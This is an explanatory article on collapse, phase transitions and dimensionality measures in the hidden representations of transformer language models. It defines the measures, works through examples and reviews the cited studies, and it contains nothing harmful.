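# Representational collapse and phase transitions in the internal geometry of large language models

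## What do "collapse" and "phase transition" mean for a language model's representations?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this, it turns each piece into a vector, or long list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. These vectors are the model's representations, or hidden states. Together they form a cloud of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Anyone with access to the model's internals can measure how many directions the cloud extends in and how far apart its points lie.

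Researchers speak of collapse when such a cloud of vectors becomes less distinct or spans fewer dimensions, and of a phase transition, a term from physics, when its shape changes suddenly. Both terms cover several effects that can occur independently. Nearly all the measurements come from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, because a closed model's vectors stay on its developer's servers.

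### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly decoder-only transformers. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) describe the version used in Meta's Llama models, whose design strongly influenced other open families such as Qwen and Mistral. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a lookup table assigns each token a vector of *d* numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) measured eight trained models with *d* from 1,536 to 5,120 and from 28 to 48 layers.

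Each layer consists of an attention block and then a feed-forward block. A block computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in:

h(i+1) = h(i) + F(i)[norm(h(i))]

Here h(i) is a token's vector before block i, and F(i) is the block's output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the sum of all previous block outputs. They also point out that the stream has no built-in axes, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the model's matrices to match, and get the same predictions. For this reason, most measures of its geometry don't change under rotation.

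Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of that token and all earlier ones, giving each a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. A causal mask gives later tokens a weight of zero, so a token's representation depends only on the text up to that point. The feed-forward block handles each token separately. It projects the token's vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back.

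Normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. Recent models such as LLaMA-4 and Qwen3 use a form called RMSNorm, according to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), and apply it to the input of each block:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

This step rescales every vector to length √d, so a block receives the direction of each residual stream vector but not its length. The stream itself stays unnormalised, and its vectors can grow from layer to layer. After the last layer, a final normalisation and one more matrix turn each vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The model uses the scores at the last token to predict the next one.

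### From vectors to a cloud with a shape

Take N representations h₁, …, h_N from one layer, with mean μ. Their covariance matrix is

C = (1/N) Σ (hₙ − μ)(hₙ − μ)ᵀ

The covariance matrix of N d-dimensional representation vectors is a d × d matrix. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the cloud of vectors, and its eigenvalues are the variances along those directions. In descending order, these variances make up the covariance spectrum. If all N vectors coincide, every variance is zero. If they lie along a line, one variance is positive and the rest are zero. If they spread equally in all directions, all d variances are equal. Real spectra fall between these extremes, and the formulas that reduce a spectrum to a single number of dimensions differ in how much weight they give to the small variances. Because the calculation subtracts the mean, the vectors can be far from the origin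 and all point in roughly the same direction, yet still vary in hundreds of directions around their centre.

The formula doesn't specify which vectors to use, and researchers choose different ones. Song and colleagues used the token vectors from one long document at a time, with up to 16,384 tokens per document, from 96 books, scientific papers and government reports. In the deeper half of their trained models, a document's vectors typically varied in the equivalent of about 117 equally used directions, out of the thousands available. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compared the last token's final-layer vector across different texts, since that vector alone produces the next-token prediction. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, grouped final-layer vectors by the token that actually came next and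 averaged each group, which gave one mean for each of the 29,233 tokens that occur in TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories.

A standard identity shows why the choice matters. Sort the points of a large cloud into groups, by text or by next token. Then

C(total) = C(within) + C(between)

where C(within) is the average of the groups' own covariance matrices, weighted by group size, and C(between) is the covariance of the group means, weighted the same way. Either term can shrink while the other stays large. Suppose the tokens of every text converge on that text's own mean, and the means stay far apart. A measurement over one text then finds complete collapse, and a measurement over the last tokens of a thousand texts finds none. Averages per next token have the opposite blind spot: averaging removes C(within) before anyone has measured it. Wu and Papyan therefore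 compute the variance around each mean separately. A bare statement that "the representations collapse at layer 20" is incomplete until its author names the cloud.

### Four kinds of collapse

The oldest of the transformer results concerns tokens that become alike with depth. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied networks made only of attention layers and proved that, under a bound on the weights, all token vectors of a text converge to one vector. Intuitively, each attention output is a weighted average, and repeated averaging evens out differences. Skip connections, the additive steps that make up the residual stream, counteract this convergence. The convergence is usually called rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are identical token vectors has rank one. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*,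 keep the name but consider it a poor one, because the rows can become arbitrarily close while the matrix still has full rank.

"Representational collapse" can refer to any of these losses, but Barbero and colleagues used it in a narrower sense in the 2024 paper. They prove that if a text of n tokens is compared with the same text with its last token repeated, the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as n grows, provided that the information about token positions fades with distance. This is because one more copy of a token shifts a weighted average less as n grows. They then gave Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google, pairs of prompts that asked how many ones a string contained, where one string was a single digit longer than the other. With around 50 ones, the difference between the final vectors was near the limit of machine precision. With strings of random digits, the effect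 appeared at greater lengths, but the difference still shrank as the strings grew. Once two vectors are identical at the stored precision, the model has to produce the same prediction for both.

Barbero and colleagues (2025) show how these two senses are related. Because of the causal mask, the final vector of the shorter text is also the second-to-last vector of the longer one. If all vectors of the longer text lie close to their common mean, its last two must lie close to each other, so rank collapse implies the narrower kind. The narrower kind does not imply rank collapse, because the last two vectors can coincide while the rest stay spread out. Rank collapse concerns the depth of the network, while the narrower kind concerns the length of the text.

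Neural collapse comes from image classification. When a classifier is trained past the point where its training error reaches zero, the final-layer vectors of each class shrink onto the class mean, and the means spread out evenly, as far apart as possible. A language model is also a classifier, with one class per vocabulary entry, although it meets almost none of the conditions under which neural collapse normally appears. Wu and Papyan trained small language models on TinyStories and found that larger models and longer training brought the representations somewhat closer to this pattern, and that this was associated with better predictions on unseen text. Neural collapse removes variation within each class, which does not help prediction, and makes the classes easier to tell apart.

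A cloud of points is low-dimensional if its points vary in only a few directions, whether or not any of them merge. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, computed the effective rank, one of the single-number summaries of the spectrum, in eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, over tokens from six kinds of text. It rose in the early layers, levelled off and fell towards the end. The effective rank can fall without any two points coinciding, just as a thousand different points can all lie on one line. Merging doesn't imply low dimensionality either. Neural collapse shrinks each class to a point but spreads the class points evenly, so with many classes the whole cloud can still extend in many directions.

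| Sense of collapse | What happens | Cloud | Varies with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank collapse | All token vectors converge | Tokens of one text | Depth | Dong and colleagues |
| Representational collapse, narrow sense | Nearly identical final vectors for distinct long texts | Last tokens of different texts | Text length | Barbero and colleagues |
| Neural collapse | One point per next token, points evenly spread | Final-layer vectors grouped by next token | Training, model size | Wu and Papyan |
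| Low dimensionality | Variance lies along few directions | Any whole cloud | Depth, in this example | Lombardo and colleagues |

"Model collapse" is the degradation of models trained partly or wholly on text that earlier models generated. Over successive rounds of training, rare content drops out and the output loses variety. Researchers can diagnose it from the outputs alone, without examining hidden states. It is distinct from the four effects in the table, any of which can also occur in a model trained only on human writing.

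### Phase transitions, strictly and loosely

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the large-scale state of a system as some condition, called the control parameter, varies smoothly. The quantity that registers the change is called the order parameter. When water boils at fixed pressure, the control parameter is temperature and the order parameter can be density, which jumps at the boiling point, where liquid and vapour coexist. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarises the textbook distinction between such first-order transitions and continuous ones, in which the order parameter grows from zero without a jump. For example, as an iron magnet cools through a critical temperature, its magnetisation rises continuously from zero, with a kink in the curve at the critical temperature, where fluctuations grow without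 limit.

Jumps and kinks in this exact sense exist only for infinitely large systems. A toy case makes this visible. Let N atomic magnets be locked together, so that all point up or all point down, in a field of strength b at temperature T (in suitable units). Their average alignment is

m = tanh(N·b / T)

For any finite N, this is a smooth curve through zero that climbs from nearly −1 to nearly +1 over a range of b proportional to T/N. It becomes a step only as N goes to infinity. Physicists call the smearing at finite N "rounding". One steep curve from one system isn't enough to establish a transition, so they repeat the measurement at several sizes and check whether the change sharpens as theory predicts.

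Every language model is finite, and it is unclear which of its dimensions should correspond to N. Width, depth and text length are all candidates. Song and colleagues lean towards depth. On a plot of two geometric quantities, the deeper layers of trained and untrained networks occupy different regions that overlap in a band. They suggest the band is a finite-depth effect and expect it to narrow in deeper networks. Another difficulty is that neural networks operate far from thermal equilibrium, according to a review by Bahri and colleagues that Hong and Hong cite, which makes "phase transition" a metaphor for a change of regime.

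Much of the literature uses "phase transition" loosely, for any abrupt change. Hong and Hong themselves apply it to a single model with 3.6 million parameters that starts producing whole words instead of fragments early in training. The loose sense is harmless as description, but it doesn't imply what the strict sense does, such as coexisting phases or predictable sharpening with size.

### Depth, training step and model size

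Papers report "phases" along three axes, and the vocabulary of physics fits depth worst. Lombardo and colleagues divide the layers of each model into three phases, which take up on average about 20, 59 and 21 per cent of the depth. At each layer they fit a linear map that predicts the model's final output, and they track how far the directions that matter most to this map turn from one layer to the next. The similarity of these directions between neighbouring layers rises, stays level and then falls, and an algorithm places one boundary in each half of the smoothed curve. It would place two boundaries on any curve of that shape, gentle or steep. The share of positions at which the model's eventual prediction already ranks first changes continuously across both boundaries.

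These are stages of a computation, and a stage along depth is not by itself a phase transition. The layer number counts steps in the computation; it is not a condition that someone sets before letting the system settle, as temperature is. Song and colleagues treat depth as the time along which a document's representations move, and use "phase" only for the region where they end up.

Training step is a more natural control parameter, since each step gives a complete network that one can run and measure. In Pythia-1.4B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training, Song and colleagues found that the share of deep-layer states in the region typical of trained models rose from almost none to a large majority between steps 256 and 512. They read this as a phase transition. No checkpoint exists between those two steps, so the data show that the rise took at most 256 steps, but not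 whether it was gradual or sudden within them. How abrupt it looks also depends on the plot's horizontal axis. On a linear axis, it looks like a vertical line, because 256 steps are about 0.2 per cent of the 143,000-step run. On a logarithmic axis, it spans one of about seventeen doublings.

Early claims about model size concerned behaviour. Hong and Hong recount how Wei and colleagues described abilities that appear abruptly once models pass a certain scale, and how Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a ten-token answer counts only if every token is right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 0.80 to 0.95, its score on the whole answer rises from 11 to 60 per cent (treating the tokens as independent). Geometric quantities avoid this all-or-nothing scoring. But in the strict definition of a phase transition, size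 goes to infinity while something else serves as the control parameter, so an author who treats model size as the control parameter needs another quantity to take to the limit.

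## How is the dimensionality of a representation measured?

Most measures of dimensionality reduce the covariance spectrum of a layer, a list of thousands of variances, to a single number that can serve as an order parameter. When the variances are very unequal, these measures can differ by a factor of ten or more. Other measures use the distances between neighbouring points to estimate the intrinsic dimension, which can be far lower than any count of the directions in which the representations vary.

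As an artificial example, suppose a cloud of points in 100-dimensional space has a variance of 100 along one principal direction and a variance of 1 along each of the other 99. The total variance is 199, so about half of it lies along a single line and the rest is spread evenly over 99 directions. One could reasonably call this cloud nearly one-dimensional or nearly 100-dimensional, depending largely on the measure.

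### Counting directions

The ordinary rank of a covariance matrix is the number of non-zero variances, which here is 100. It is of little use for measured data, because rounding error alone can keep a variance above zero. Software can ignore values below some threshold, but then the rank depends on the threshold.

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), ran into a related problem in signal processing. They wanted to adjust parameters until a matrix lost rank, and an integer that stays constant and then jumps gives an optimisation method nothing to follow. Their replacement varies continuously. Applied to a covariance matrix with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, it first turns each variance into a share of the total and then takes the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

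pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

effective rank = exp(S)

The quantity S is the matrix entropy, or von Neumann entropy. If k directions share the variance equally, each share is 1/k, the entropy is ln k and the effective rank is k. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and that rotating or rescaling the data does not change it. They illustrated it with a 4 × 4 matrix whose off-diagonal entries grow with a correlation ρ. The ordinary rank stays at 4 for any ρ between −1 and 1, while the effective rank falls from 4 at ρ = 0 to about 3.1 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.5 at ρ = 0.9.

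In the artificial spectrum, the large direction has a share of 0.503 and contributes 0.35 to the entropy. The 99 small directions each have a share of 0.005 and together contribute 2.63. The entropy is therefore 2.98, and the effective rank is about 20.

Roy and Vetterli also gave the effective rank a concrete meaning using a 1960 result by Campbell. If we draw R independent vectors from the cloud and multiply together one coordinate from each, the product expands into d^R terms, one for every way of choosing a principal direction for each vector. Most of these terms have negligible variance. The number needed to approximate the product, with an error that vanishes as R grows, increases roughly as the effective rank to the power R. In this sense, about 20 of the 100 directions are significant per vector.

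Another of their theorems states that the effective rank of a sum of two covariance matrices is never more than the sum of their effective ranks. The covariance of a cloud made of groups is the sum of a within-group part and a between-group part, so the cloud's effective rank can't exceed the sum of the effective ranks of those parts. It never falls below the smaller of the two, but it can be much lower than the larger. For example, the 99 equal directions alone have an effective rank of 99, and adding the large direction lowers it to 20. A fall in effective rank therefore doesn't imply that the cloud lost variance in any direction, because the variance in one direction may have grown.

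Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, applied the effective rank to image models trained without labels, to judge the quality of their representations without a labelled test set. They argued from Cover's theorem that a linear classifier does better on its training data when its input has higher rank. But they took the entropy over the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the vectors themselves. For a centred cloud, these are proportional to the standard deviations, so the ratio between the largest and smallest entries of the artificial spectrum is 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, and the effective rank is 88. Their formula also leaves the mean in the data, which alone gives a cloud far from the origin one large singular value.

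*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) also uses the name RankMe, but computes it from the variances, which gives 20 for the same cloud. Both versions are effective ranks in Roy and Vetterli's sense, but the variance version is the effective rank of the covariance matrix, while the other is that of the data matrix. Campbell's derivation uses shares of variance, so his argument supports the variance version as a count of significant directions in a cloud. From here on, "effective rank" means the variance version.

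The participation ratio squares the variances, which gives the large ones more weight:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ² = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

For the artificial spectrum, the participation ratio is 199² / (10,000 + 99), or about 3.9. The 99 small directions hold half of the variance but contribute only 1 per cent of the denominator. The formula can also be read as a probability. If we pick two units of variance at random, with replacement, Σ pᵢ² is the probability that both belong to the same direction, and the participation ratio is the inverse of that probability.

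The stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest single variance, is even more extreme. Its value here is 1.99. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) point out in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* that, for centred data, the stable rank is identical to a measure other researchers call NE Sum.

All of these counts based on variances belong to one family, with a parameter q that sets the emphasis on large shares:

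D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The formula gives the ordinary rank at q = 0, the effective rank in the limit q → 1, the participation ratio at q = 2 and the stable rank in the limit q → ∞. The value never rises as q increases, so the participation ratio can't exceed the effective rank. If the two agree, the directions in use have similar variances. If the effective rank is 20 and the participation ratio is 4, a few directions dominate and a long tail of weak ones holds much of the remaining variance.

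Many papers instead report how many principal components it takes to hold 95 per cent of the variance:

k(95) = the smallest k for which λ₁ + … + λ_k ≥ 0.95 · Σ λᵢ

The artificial spectrum needs 91 components to reach 95 per cent of the variance, the large one and 90 small ones. It needs 81 to reach 90 per cent and only one to reach 50 per cent. If the large variance grows from 100 to 1,881, that direction alone reaches 95 per cent and the count falls to 1. Until then the small directions largely determine the count, so two clouds can have similar counts but very different participation ratios.

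| Measure | One variance of 100 and 99 of 1 | The 99 variances of 1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | 100 | 99 |
| Components for 95% of variance | 91 | 95 |
| RankMe from singular values | 88 | 99 |
| Effective rank, from variances | 20 | 99 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 99 |
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 99 |

### The slope of the spectrum

Instead of counting directions, one can describe how quickly the variances decline. Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, in *α-ReQ* (2022), started from recordings of the visual cortex in mice and macaques. In these recordings, the variance along the i-th principal direction was roughly proportional to 1/i. They found that image models have spectra of a similar form, a power law:

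λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

A power law is a straight line with slope −α on a plot of log λᵢ against log i, so one can estimate α by fitting a line to the plot. When α = 0 the spectrum is flat, and when α = 1 the variance halves whenever the rank i doubles. Agrawal and colleagues argued that a good representation should have an α near 1. They proved bounds for a linear model trained on top of the representation, which show that gradient descent can need much longer to fit the training data when α is large and that the guarantee on new data is weaker when α is small. Li and colleagues also report power-law spectra in language models.

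The exponent α doesn't depend on the width of the model, as Li and colleagues note, whereas the counts of directions do. This makes α attractive for comparing models of different widths. For example, a spectrum with α = 1 has an effective rank of about 180 and a participation ratio of about 34 if it has 1,000 directions, but about 425 and 48 if it has 4,000. Dividing a count by the width doesn't remove the dependence on width. Arputharaj and colleagues generated spectra with 100 to 5,000 directions and varied α. They found that the counts grow more slowly than the width for any positive α, so the normalised values fall as the model gets wider.

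A measured spectrum is only roughly a power law, so the fitted slope depends on which ranks are included. Arputharaj and colleagues fitted from rank 10 up to 90 per cent of the width. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, used ranks 100 to 200 for language models with 12 layers, 200 to 400 for 36 layers and 400 to 800 for 48 layers. They wanted to measure the tail of directions that a model has not learned, and reasoned that this tail begins at a higher rank in larger models because they learn more features. Both choices are defensible, but the α values from the two studies are not comparable.

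In the artificial spectrum, a fit over all 100 ranks gives an α of about 0.2. A fit that starts at rank 2 or later gives exactly 0, and would still do so if the largest variance were a million. An exponent fitted to the tail therefore doesn't reflect the growth of a single dominant direction, which is the change that affects the participation ratio most. Some spectra also don't fit a straight line well. For real image models, Arputharaj and colleagues plotted spectra that stay nearly flat over most ranks and then drop steeply at the end.

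### Cosine similarity and IsoScore

Anisotropy, the uneven use of directions, has a much older measure in language research. One draws random pairs of representations and averages the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors is close to 1 if all the vectors point in nearly the same direction. Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that it approached 1 in some cases for language models of that time. Several later studies described the representations as lying in a "narrow cone".

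The average cosine over all pairs equals ‖ū‖², where ū is the mean of the vectors after each is scaled to length 1. It measures how strongly the vectors share one direction as seen from the origin, which depends more on where the cloud lies than on its shape. In the earlier example of 99 equal directions, with normally distributed points, moving the centre of the cloud from the origin to a point 30 units away raises the average cosine from 0 to about 0.9, but leaves the covariance matrix and every count based on it unchanged. Conversely, points on a single line through the origin, half on each side, have an average cosine of 0 although their cloud is one-dimensional.

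Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) made this their main criticism in *IsoScore*. They found that the mean vector's coordinates in OpenAI's GPT-2 range from about −32 to 198, and subtracting such a mean makes almost any set of vectors look isotropic by average cosine. They concluded that average cosine does not measure isotropy at all, which is right if isotropy means equal variance in all directions. The shared mean still affects a model's computation, though, because RMSNorm divides each vector by its full length, so a large shared component shrinks the differences between tokens before they reach the next block.

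Their own measure, IsoScore, uses only the covariance. It takes the n variances along the principal directions, scales that list to length √n and calculates how far the result lies from a list of n ones. Call the scaled list v. The distance becomes an "isotropy defect" δ between 0 and 1, and two more steps turn it into a score:

δ = ‖v − (1, …, 1)‖ / √(2(n − √n))

k = (n − δ²(n − √n))² / n

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (n − 1)

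The score is 1 for a ball and 0 for a line. Rudman and colleagues interpret k as the number of dimensions the cloud uses uniformly. Substituting the first formula into the second gives k = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², which is the participation ratio. IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The artificial spectrum scores 0.03. Within one model, the two measures contain the same information, but they can rank clouds differently across models of different widths. For example, a participation ratio of 40 corresponds to an IsoScore of 0.04 with 1,000 coordinates and 0.01 with 4,000.

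### Dimension from distances between neighbours

None of the measures so far accounts for curvature. Points on a circle need two linear directions, but one number, the angle, is enough to locate each point, so the circle's intrinsic dimension is one. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) describes the intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of coordinates that specify a data point with almost no loss of information.

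They estimated it with TwoNN, a method that Facco and colleagues published in 2017. It needs only two distances per point: r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest. The idea is that the volume of a ball of radius r grows as r^D in D dimensions. Suppose the density of points is constant within the small ball that reaches out to the second neighbour. The first neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in that ball, and the probability that it lies within a smaller radius r is the ratio of the two volumes, (r / r₂)^D. For the ratio μ = r₂ / r₁, this means

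P(μ > x) = x^(−D), for x ≥ 1

This is a Pareto distribution with shape D. The density cancels out, so the distribution is the same in crowded and sparse regions of the cloud. The median ratio is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred. The two distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface.

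To go from ratios to a dimension, one multiplies the probability densities of the N observed ratios, treating them as independent, and looks for the D that makes the product largest. The logarithm of that product is

N ln D − (D + 1) Σ ln μᵢ

Setting its derivative with respect to D to zero gives

D = N / Σ ln μᵢ

The estimate of D is one divided by the observed average of ln μ, because its expected value is 1/D. If the logarithms of 1,000 ratios add up to 100, the estimate is 10.

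Levina and Bickel had proposed a related estimator in 2004. It uses the k nearest neighbours of each point instead of two. Given the distance r_k to the k-th neighbour, the k − 1 closer ones should be scattered evenly through the ball that it defines, and the logarithms of r_k / r_j should again average 1/D. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied this form to hidden states that they had collected while models solved mathematical word problems:

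D = [ (1 / (N(k − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ ln(r_k(i) / r_j(i)) ]⁻¹

Here j runs from 1 to k − 1. With k = 2, the formula reduces to TwoNN. A larger k reduces noise by averaging over more distances, but the density then has to be constant over a larger ball. Zhang and colleagues averaged the logarithms over all points and inverted once at the end. Inverting at each point and then averaging the resulting dimensions gives an estimate at least as high, because the mean of reciprocals is never below the reciprocal of the mean.

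The answer may also depend on the distance at which one looks. A sheet of paper is three-dimensional to an observer that compares distances smaller than its thickness and two-dimensional at larger distances. Noise in a cloud acts like thickness, and TwoNN works at the smallest distances available. Gride, a generalisation of TwoNN, varies the scale. It compares the distances to the k-th and the 2k-th neighbour, μ = r₂ₖ / rₖ, and finds the D that makes the observed ratios most probable under the density

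L(μ) = D (μ^D − 1)^(k−1) / (B(k, k) · μ^(D(2k−1)+1))

B(k, k) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. At k = 1 the expression becomes D · μ^(−(D+1)), the TwoNN density. For larger k the maximum has no simple formula, so a computer has to search for it. One repeats the estimate with increasing k and looks for a range where it barely changes. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) chose k = 16 this way and so compared the 16th and 32nd neighbours. Their clouds were the last-token representations of 9,181 exam questions in Llama and Mistral models. With no worked examples in the prompt, the highest estimated dimension at any layer of the original Llama-3-8B was about 14, although its vectors have 4,096 coordinates.

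In *Less is More*, Ruppik and colleagues (2025) estimated dimension locally instead of assuming that it is the same throughout the cloud. For each of 60,000 token representations, they applied TwoNN to only its 128 nearest neighbours. The estimates varied widely from token to token in RoBERTa, an older language model that fills in masked words. The researchers then used the mean of these local estimates, which may differ from the TwoNN estimate for the full cloud.

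### A surface that fills a hundred directions

Linear and intrinsic dimension differ on the surface of a sphere. Latitude and longitude locate every point, so the surface's intrinsic dimension is 2. Points spread evenly over the surface have the same variance along all three axes, so the effective rank and the participation ratio are both 3.

With more bending, the gap can be as large as one likes. Let s and t be two angles, chosen independently and uniformly, and map each pair to a point with 100 coordinates:

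cos s, sin s, cos 2s, sin 2s, …, cos 25s, sin 25s,

cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 25t, sin 25t

Two numbers determine each point, so the points form a surface. But every coordinate has a variance of ½ and no two coordinates are correlated, so the covariance matrix is ½ times the identity, as it is for a round ball in 100 dimensions. The effective rank and the participation ratio are therefore both 100, the IsoScore is 1 and α is 0. No measure based on the covariance can distinguish this surface from the ball. TwoNN gives a value near 2 for the surface, which does distinguish it, if the sample is dense enough for neighbouring points to lie on a nearly flat patch.

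Language models contain at least simple versions of such curves. Doimo and colleagues cite work which found that models represent days, months and years with circular and cylindrical features. The two kinds of dimension describe different properties of these features, and neither is the "true" one. A matrix that has to preserve the surface above needs all 100 directions, and the next layer begins by multiplying its normalised input by matrices. The intrinsic dimension concerns how many things vary independently among the inputs.

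The intrinsic dimension is a lower bound on the ordinary rank, but it can exceed the weighted counts. If the points of the artificial spectrum follow a normal distribution, they vary in all 100 directions around any position, so their intrinsic dimension is 100, while their participation ratio is only 3.9. Stretching one direction changes the balance of the variances but not the number of coordinates needed to locate a point. Rudman and colleagues list this insensitivity to a dominant direction among the failings of intrinsic dimension as a measure of isotropy. Intrinsic dimension is meant to count the coordinates, however, and for that purpose the insensitivity is correct.

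The two kinds of dimension also correlate differently with accuracy in trained networks. Arputharaj and colleagues computed both for 260 image models and compared them with the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each model's representations. Lower intrinsic dimension went with higher accuracy on all six datasets, with rank correlations from −0.18 to −0.76. Higher values of the singular-value version of RankMe went with higher accuracy, with significant correlations of 0.22 to 0.46 on five of the six. The representations of the more accurate models thus tended to be spread over more linear directions but lie on a surface of fewer intrinsic dimensions. The correlations varied with architecture and training method, and none of the models was a language model.

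## What can make a dimensionality measurement misleading?

Even with a fixed formula, a measured dimensionality can depend on a few extreme values, where the cloud of points lies, the sample size, or the axes used to describe the vectors. With a sample of only 483 sentences, for example, pure noise in 4,096 dimensions looks about 432-dimensional.

### A few coordinates can dominate

The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in four older models, GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Each model has 768 coordinates, so if all contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13 per cent of the average cosine. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied more than 99 per cent. The largest share in Word2Vec and GloVe,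 which give each word one fixed vector, was about 11 per cent.

A coordinate with a large but constant value would raise every cosine by a similar amount and hardly affect which pairs of vectors look most alike. To test whether the dominant coordinates behaved this way, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the ones that contributed most to the cosine and checked how much of the variation in the old cosines the new ones explained. In XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained only 3 per cent of the variation after one coordinate was removed. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82 per cent after one was removed and 23 per cent after three. Timkey and van Schijndel also set single coordinates to zero and found that those that dominated the cosine did not have a dominant effect on the models' predictions.

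Outlier coordinates also lower dimension counts based on variance. If one coordinate holds a share s of the total variance, the largest principal component holds at least that share, so the participation ratio can't exceed 1/s². Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found 41 per cent of the variance of GPT-2's sentence vectors in one coordinate. This caps the participation ratio at about 6, and the vectors used only about two dimensions.

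Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The cosines then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. Parupudi removed the leading principal directions instead. In nine models with a dominant coordinate, removing ten directions raised the average rank correlation between cosine and the similarity labels of seven datasets from 0.32 to 0.42. It also closed 87 per cent of the gap between cosine and the best alternative similarity measure, whereas removing ten random directions closed only 10 per cent. But in ten models without a dominant coordinate, removing the leading directions lowered the correlation slightly, because those directions carried useful information despite their large variance.

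In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) checked whether outlier coordinates drive the effective rank and participation ratio in eight newer models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They took 2,048 token vectors per model, by default from the last layer, and clipped the five highest-variance coordinates to within three standard deviations of the mean. Before clipping, the highest-variance coordinate held 9 per cent of the variance on average, and the top five held 19 per cent. Clipping did not change the order in which either measure ranked the eight models.

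This is reassuring about rare extreme values in the last layer, but clipping can't rule out every kind of outlier. If a coordinate is zero for 99 tokens in 100 and huge for the remaining one, clipping removes about 90 per cent of its variance. But it removes only about 0.5 per cent of the variance of a normally distributed coordinate, however large that variance is, so a coordinate that varies widely across all tokens is left almost unchanged.

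In the middle layers of all eight models, Chakraborty and colleagues found both measures at their lowest possible value, which means that almost all the variance lay along one direction. This result is harder to interpret because a single extreme token can produce it. Suppose 99 of 100 token vectors have a total variance of 1 and the hundredth lies 100 units from their mean. That token adds a variance of 99 along its own direction, so the participation ratio is about 1.02 however the other 99 vectors are spread. Massive activations, which are coordinates far larger than the rest in a few tokens' vectors, can have this effect. Repeating the measurement without those tokens shows whether the remaining vectors are also low-dimensional.

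### A mean far from the origin

If the mean of a cloud lies a distance m from the origin and the total variance is V, the average cosine is approximately

m² / (m² + V)

The formula depends only on the total variance, not on how that variance is divided among directions. The earlier cloud with 99 equal directions had an average cosine of about 0.9 when its centre was 30 units from the origin. A normally distributed cloud could have the same total variance along a single line at a right angle to its mean. At the same distance, its average cosine would be almost the same, but its effective rank would be 1 instead of 99.

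A single outlier coordinate can pull the mean far from the origin. In XLNet's final layer, Timkey and van Schijndel measured a mean of 180 in one coordinate, while the other coordinates averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. They concluded that the "narrow cone" reported in earlier studies lies along one or a few axes and is not a property of the whole space.

In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) trained models with a penalty on average cosine similarity, which other researchers had proposed to make representations more isotropic. The penalty changed the mean of the representations but not how evenly their variance was distributed.

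The mean can also distort the variance-based counts if the calculation doesn't subtract it. The matrix then contains an extra term μμᵀ, which acts like an additional direction with variance m². For the cloud with 99 equal directions, this term lowers the participation ratio from 99 to 1.2 and the effective rank from 99 to 2.2. Subtracting the mean fixes this completely unless a few extreme tokens pulled the mean away from the origin, because those tokens remain extreme after centring.

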